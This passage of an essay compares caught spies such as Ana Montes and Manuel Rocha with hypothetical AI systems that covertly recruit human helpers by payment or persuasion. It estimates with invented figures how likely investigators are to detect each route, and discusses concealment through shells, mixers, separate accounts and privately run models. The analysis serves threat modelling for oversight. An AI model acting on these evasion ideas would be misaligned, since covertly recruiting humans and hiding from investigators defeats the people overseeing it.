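Ana Montes analysed Latin America for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military. She was angry about US support for the rebels in Nicaragua. In 1984 a fellow student who was secretly working for Cuba asked her to help some friends translate news articles. That December the student introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer, and over dinner Montes agreed to help. She spied for more than 16 years, until her arrest in September 2001.

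The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) found no credible evidence that Montes had accepted payments anywhere near as large as those to Ames and Hanssen. Montes said she would have refused an offer of money. The finding does not rule out small payments, such as expenses, but she owned one modest flat and had no unexplained fortune for a colleague to notice.

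Montes was also careful about documents. She memorised what she read and wrote it down elsewhere, whereas Ames carried bags of documents out of his office. But she couldn't avoid contact with her handlers, and for years she met them every two or three weeks, usually in restaurants near a metro station.

The Washington Times (2003) reports that Ana Montes first came under suspicion in 1994. The inspector general's review mentions a colleague who expressed concern in 1996, but the DIA found too little to justify an investigation. Scott Carmichael, the DIA investigator who handled that concern, later wrote a book about how he recognised her from a few facts the FBI had about an unnamed Cuban agent. Once she was a suspect, the case moved quickly. She spied without pay but still had to buy equipment. According to the FBI's affidavit, agents recovered deleted messages from a laptop in her flat,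 and a shop's records showed that she had bought it in 1996.

Manuel Rocha, a former US ambassador to Bolivia, seems to have lasted much longer as an agent. He pleaded guilty in 2024 to acting as an agent of Cuba and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors say he had worked for Cuba since at least 1981. The criminal complaint describes no payments from Cuba.

The FBI received information about Rocha from a source it hasn't named. In November 2022, an undercover agent claiming to represent Cuban intelligence wrote to him on WhatsApp. They met three times, and Rocha talked proudly about decades of secret work. The Associated Press later reported that a Cuban defector had named him as early as 2006. A retired CIA operative passed the warning on, but the CIA apparently didn't believe it.

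| Spy | Active | Money received | Earliest reported warning | Arrest | What identified the spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1985–94 | About $2.5 million | 1989 | 1994 | Deposits that matched his meetings |
| Hanssen | 1979–81, 1985–91, 1999–2001 | More than $600,000 | 1990 | 2001 | Information the FBI received |
| Montes | 1984–2001 | No large payments found | 1994 or 1996 | 2001 | Facts about an unnamed agent that fitted her |
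| Rocha | From 1981 or earlier | None described in the complaint | 2006 | 2023 | Information the FBI received, then his own words |

Ames and Hanssen each spied for about nine years in total, if Hanssen's long breaks don't count. Montes lasted nearly twice as long, and Rocha perhaps four times as long, though nobody has shown that he was active throughout. This fits Davis's view, but these are only four people, and they differed in other ways. Montes and Rocha, who spied out of belief, worked for Cuba, while Ames and Hanssen, who were paid, worked for Moscow. Montes also took precautions that Ames didn't bother with.

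In every case, somebody had a suspicion at least four years before the arrest. Investigators could check the warnings about Ames and Hanssen by looking at their bank accounts, which would show whether they had more money than they should. They had no such test for the doubts about Montes and Rocha. Payment therefore made a suspicion easier to confirm, but only if an investigator looked, and in Hanssen's case nobody did.

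A covert employer of couriers would be harder to notice than the KGB. Ames's spending stood out because he received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and worked for an agency that was supposed to watch its staff for signs of treason. A $25 fee wouldn't change how a courier lives, and nobody vets her. But the employer might be easier to trace once somebody did notice. The KGB paid Ames in cash, so his banks knew he had deposited the money but not where he got it, whereas a transfer through a marketplace starts from a client's account.

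### The spies nobody caught

A bigger problem with these cases is that all four people were caught. One counterintelligence official told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that "we only really catch the dumb spies", and attributed Montes's capture to luck. If he is right, we can learn little from the known cases about careful spies of either kind.

Larger samples have the same defect. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), written for PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre, covers American spies since 1947. It reports that 80% of those who had begun spying since 1990 received no money, and that divided loyalties had become a more common motive. At face value, this seems to contradict Davis, because the authorities found these recent spies even though most were unpaid.

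But an unpaid spy isn't necessarily a believer. Brian Regan, who worked at the US agency that runs spy satellites, drafted a letter asking Iraq for $13 million. The FBI arrested him in 2001 before he had sold anything. Some people in Herbig's 80% also tried to sell secrets and never got paid. Because attempts that fail early are short as well as unpaid, simply comparing how long paid and unpaid spies lasted would make spying out of belief look riskier than it is.

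The proportions also depend on how many spies of each kind there are:

paid share of caught spies = P × a ÷ (P × a + U × b)

Suppose 20 of 100 caught spies were paid and 80 were unpaid. There might have been 100 paid and 400 unpaid spies, with investigators catching a fifth of each. Or there might have been 40 paid and 1,600 unpaid spies, with investigators catching half of the paid ones but only 5% of the unpaid ones. The court records would look the same in both cases. Nobody knows how many spies of each kind there were, so we can't tell from the records which kind is easier to catch.

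Who gets caught also depends on how many investigators are available. According to the Miami Herald, the counterintelligence expert Chris Simmons says that after the Montes arrest his team was busy questioning her and assessing the damage, which left "essentially no one" to work on another suspected Cuban agent. The attacks of 11 September 2001, ten days before her arrest, also shifted the agency's attention to terrorism. If that suspect was a spy, he may be missing from every study for reasons unrelated to whether Cuba paid him.

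The files of the service that ran the spies would give a fairer sample, because they would list agents whether or not anyone caught them. They would still omit people the service tried and failed to recruit. No comparable archive of covert recruitment exists for AI systems, and a collection of incidents that companies noticed would have the same bias as a list of convicted spies.

### Paying people who persuade

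A controller can combine the two routes by paying a few influencers with large audiences, who then persuade their followers, as prosecutors say RT did through the company in Tennessee. A follower who shares a video or turns up at a protest receives no money and has never heard from the controller. An investigator who searches her phone can trace the influence only as far as the influencer, but the influencer's bank records may help trace the money back towards the controller.

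In advertising, payment can easily be hidden behind what looks like ordinary persuasion. Daniel Ershov, Yanting He and Stephan Seiler, in *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?*, analysed more than 100 million Twitter posts about brands and estimated that 96% of the sponsored ones didn't disclose the sponsorship. They had no record of who had paid whom, so they inferred from the posts which ones were sponsored. If their method mistook many enthusiastic customers for paid influencers, the true share would be lower.

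European consumer authorities checked 576 influencers and found that 97% published commercial content but only 20% always disclosed it, according to results the European Commission published in February 2024. About 80% therefore failed to disclose at least some of the time. This figure counts influencers, so it isn't comparable with the 96%, which counts posts, because one influencer can publish many posts and disclose some of them. Both results still suggest that hiding a sponsor is common even where the law forbids it.

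Sponsored posts are public, so an authority can examine hundreds of influencers and then demand their contracts, which it couldn't do with private messages. But if most sponsored posts lack a label, a missing label is almost no evidence that a foreign state or an AI system is involved, and someone looking for a covert political sponsor would mainly find cosmetics companies.

If a controller persuades an influencer to promote its cause for free, there is even less to find, because she has no sponsor to disclose and no invoice. The mixed route does leave payments that investigators can follow, but it needs very few. If each paid person had a 1% chance of exposing the operation, three influencers would create about a 3% chance of exposure, however many followers they had. The followers might notice that something was wrong, but they could report only the influencer.

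Large fees are easier to notice than small ones, so 1% may be too low for someone who earns $100,000 per video. A controller could instead pay many minor influencers a few hundred dollars each. This would look more like ordinary advertising, but more people could reveal the payments.

### Invented numbers for the two routes

Nobody has measured the chance of stopping a covert AI operation on either route, and the spy cases aren't enough to estimate it. All the inputs in the table are invented. They illustrate how a comparison would depend on four factors: the chances that a record exists, that someone notices it, that it leads to the controller, and that this happens in time.

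| Operation | Record exists | Someone notices | Leads to the controller | In time | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Persuasion | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.27% |
| Payment through shells or a mixer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.24% |
| The same, but the concealment looks odd | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.48% |
| Persuasion with better-hidden accounts | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.05% |

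With the inputs in the first two rows, an operation that uses payment is more than four times as likely to be stopped as one that uses persuasion. Payment scores higher on everything except timing, where the two are equal. The 0.6 for persuasion allows for phone calls, deleted chats and people who forget what someone told them.

If the controller hides its payments well enough to cut the tracing factor from 0.5 to 0.1, persuasion becomes slightly more exposed than payment. With the other inputs unchanged, payment is more exposed only if investigators can trace more than about one in nine (0.11) of the suspicious payments they notice. That seems likely for careless payers, but neither the research on mixers nor the record on shell companies gives a reliable figure for careful ones.

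The reversal is easily undone, though. Concealment can draw attention, as when a Turkish company paid a video producer for telephones. If concealment doubled the chance that someone noticed the payment, payment would again be the more exposed route, at 0.48%. A persuader who also used better-hidden accounts and a privately run model might cut the tracing factor for persuasion by the same four fifths, from 0.3 to 0.06. Payment would then again be more than four times as exposed as persuasion. Payment becomes the safer route only if its source is easier to hide than the source of a message.

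An operation that relied on plain, unconcealed payments would still escape almost 99 times out of 100. Even if every payment that someone noticed were traced to the controller, the chance of stopping the operation would only double, to 2.4%. Raising the chance of noticing payment from 5% to 50% would raise the chance of stopping the operation to about 12%. The same tenfold improvement in noticing persuasion would raise the chance of stopping a persuasion operation from 0.27% to 2.7%.

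The Ames case fits this pattern, since his deposits exposed him within months once a team asked for them. But it doesn't confirm the 5%, because an intelligence agency with a suspect and a list of lost agents is in a very different position from a bank that sees one small fee among millions.

### What a hundred recruits would change

The table treats each operation as having a single chance of exposure, but a large operation involves many people, and any of them might expose it. If each recruit independently has the same small chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does grows quickly with the number of recruits. The same is true of the people a persuader approaches.

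| Number of recruits | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

These chances are invented too, but the table shows that adding recruits can raise the risk of exposure more than good concealment lowers it. A controller that made each recruit ten times less likely to expose it, then hired ten times as many, would be back at a 63% chance of exposure. Karnofsky's AI systems could run many copies of themselves without adding witnesses, but every human ally they needed would be a witness.

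The same arithmetic applies to people who act from conviction, so it would favour persuasion only if persuaded recruits were less likely to talk or the controller needed fewer of them. Believers may well be more loyal. Montes described her work as a moral duty and kept it up for years for no other reward. But believers also change their minds, and paid helpers may stay quiet as long as the money arrives. No study seems to have compared how often paid and persuaded helpers report the people behind them.

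The weakest assumption is that each recruit's chance of exposing the plan is independent of the others'. Recruits who answer the same advertisement or deal with the same account encounter the same flaws. Suppose half of all operations are designed so well that no recruit ever notices anything, while in the other half each recruit has a 2% chance of exposing the plan. The average chance per recruit is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 recruits exposes a randomly chosen operation falls from 63% to 43%. An outsider who assumed independence would overestimate the chance of catching the operation.

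Recruits also tend to be exposed together because they share flaws, for instance when one marketplace account has hired them all. A controller could give each recruit a separate account and story, but would then have to maintain more accounts and pass more identity checks.

Persuasion often works through friends, which also gives an investigator who finds one recruit a route to the rest. The student who introduced Montes to Cuban intelligence was both her friend and a fellow agent, so each could have betrayed the other. When they fell out in about 1988, the Cubans made a point of assuring Montes that they still trusted her, and nothing came of the quarrel. Strangers who each take a job from a website don't provide this route, because they don't know each other's names.

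Someone on the controller's side can expose all the recruits at once, whatever their motives and however careful they have been. The Soviet officials who secretly worked for the CIA were mostly unconnected with each other, and some had taken great care to hide, but Ames could name them because he had access to the files. Hanssen never told the Russians his name, but the FBI still identified him from information it received.

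An AI controller might have no colleagues who could sell its files. This would remove one of the main ways spies get caught, whether they were paid or persuaded. But if the AI runs on a company's servers, the company may have a record of everyone the AI has contacted. If it relies on human allies to rent servers and sign contracts, one of them could still copy its list of recruits and take it to the police.
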